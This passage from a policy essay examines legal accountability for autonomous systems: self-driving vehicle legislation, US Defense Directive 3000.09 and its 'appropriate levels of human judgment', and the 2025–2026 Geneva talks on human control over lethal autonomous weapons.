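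An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must satisfy the government that the vehicle drives safely and legally. The vehicle must drive at least as well as careful and competent human drivers. If it breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, make it fix the software or withdraw its authorisation. A vehicle with nobody in it to take over also needs a licensed operator.

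Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If the delivery company needs its operator to watch for cyclists and brake, its vehicles don't qualify as self-driving. The company can use vehicles that are safe without her or vehicles that a person drives, but it can't rely on an operator whom it has made unable to help.

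Handing control back to the user is the difficult part. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand" telling her to take over, and she loses her immunity if she hasn't done so by the end of the transition period. To be authorised, the vehicle must give her enough time to prepare and must be able to cope safely if she doesn't respond. A warning 1.5 seconds before an impact would not be enough. In Beckers and colleagues' experiment, people blamed Robyn for not taking over at once, which suggests that the public might judge a user more harshly than this law would.

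The Act also makes it a crime to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, and for the responsible companies to mislead regulators about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt. The Act therefore does punish bad states of mind, but in the people who make the decisions that matter. Crash victims don't have to wait for fault to be settled, because under an earlier Act of 2018 the vehicle's insurer pays them first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

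A disadvantage is that there may be no criminal trial when an authorised vehicle drives dangerously and kills someone, if nobody lied to the regulator. For families who want to see someone convicted, this is a responsibility gap created by statute. The public may get safer roads in exchange. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so the idea is still largely untested.

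### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on weapons leaves accountability with the people who use them and gives little detail about how much control those people need. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase dates from 2012, and the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. The directive is department policy, so breaking it isn't in itself a war crime. Garamone (2023) explained in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

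The appropriate level of human involvement varies by weapon, mission and surroundings, and even between functions of one weapon. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly think the right kind of control depends on the weapon's use, but they want rules to set the kind of control for each use, while the directive leaves this to the department.

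The American argument for flexibility is that no single threshold fits every weapon, and that talk of "control" can distract from the rule that people answer for lethal decisions. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on the assumption that people can fairly answer for a decision however little judgement they put into it. The Lieber Institute's article gives reason to doubt this when it describes Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to generate human targets. A person approved each target, but with almost no judgement. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each one, and about 10% of the targets were errors. At that rate, a person would get through 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong.

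On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what protections there would be if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

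NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version of American targeting doctrine approved in April describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put people on the loop rather than in it. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice, but much also depends on which decisions count as critical.

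### What states agreed in Geneva

Most governments want an international rule on how much control people must keep, and of what kind. They have discussed it for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By December 2025 a group of government experts had a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

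Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, which is control through planning of the sort that Roorda and Wood defend. They should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, which concerns the degree of control at the moment of use. To improve the quality of control, they should provide interfaces that operators can understand, training in what the weapon can and can't do, and measures against automation bias. The draft also states that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

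Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that American delegates objected to the central phrase as a new term that humanitarian law doesn't require and that states understand differently. In March 2026 the Americans rejected the words "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. Good faith and care describe a person's attitude, so a conscientious officer with 20 seconds per target could have both and still have little control.

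Another delegation argued, in a United Nations transcript of the talks, that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a violation. This is only partly right, because the commander whose weapon hit the bus might have had excellent control by the draft's standards and still have lacked the intent required for a war crime. But a rule on control would give a court a standard for judging her conduct. If the rule required her to keep the weapon inside a set area and she let it leave, she would find it much harder to argue that she took no unjustified risk.

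The experts adopted a non-binding final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. Late changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Good control depends on most of these, and without them it is hard to trace harm back to a developer. The report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, as the group's chair told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

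The order of the words also mattered. A few days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the campaigner Bonnie Docherty had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate, describing the text shortly before its adoption, gave the phrase as "control and human judgment", which a government could take to mean that the judgement must be human but some of the control need not be. Turkey also put on record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

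At the same session the chair explained that a system can fall outside the text's definition of an autonomous weapon if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The system still meets the definition if they name only a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack. The soldier in Wood's example, who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a map square, would therefore be using an autonomous weapon, even if Wood is right that she has willed each strike.

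The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and seven countries led by Brazil and Austria, among others, proposed to start negotiating rules. Instead, the members agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working out an instrument, without committing to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The experts can still recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until at least 2028, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon is accountable under laws that depend on her intent and knowledge, and her government decides how much control she must have.
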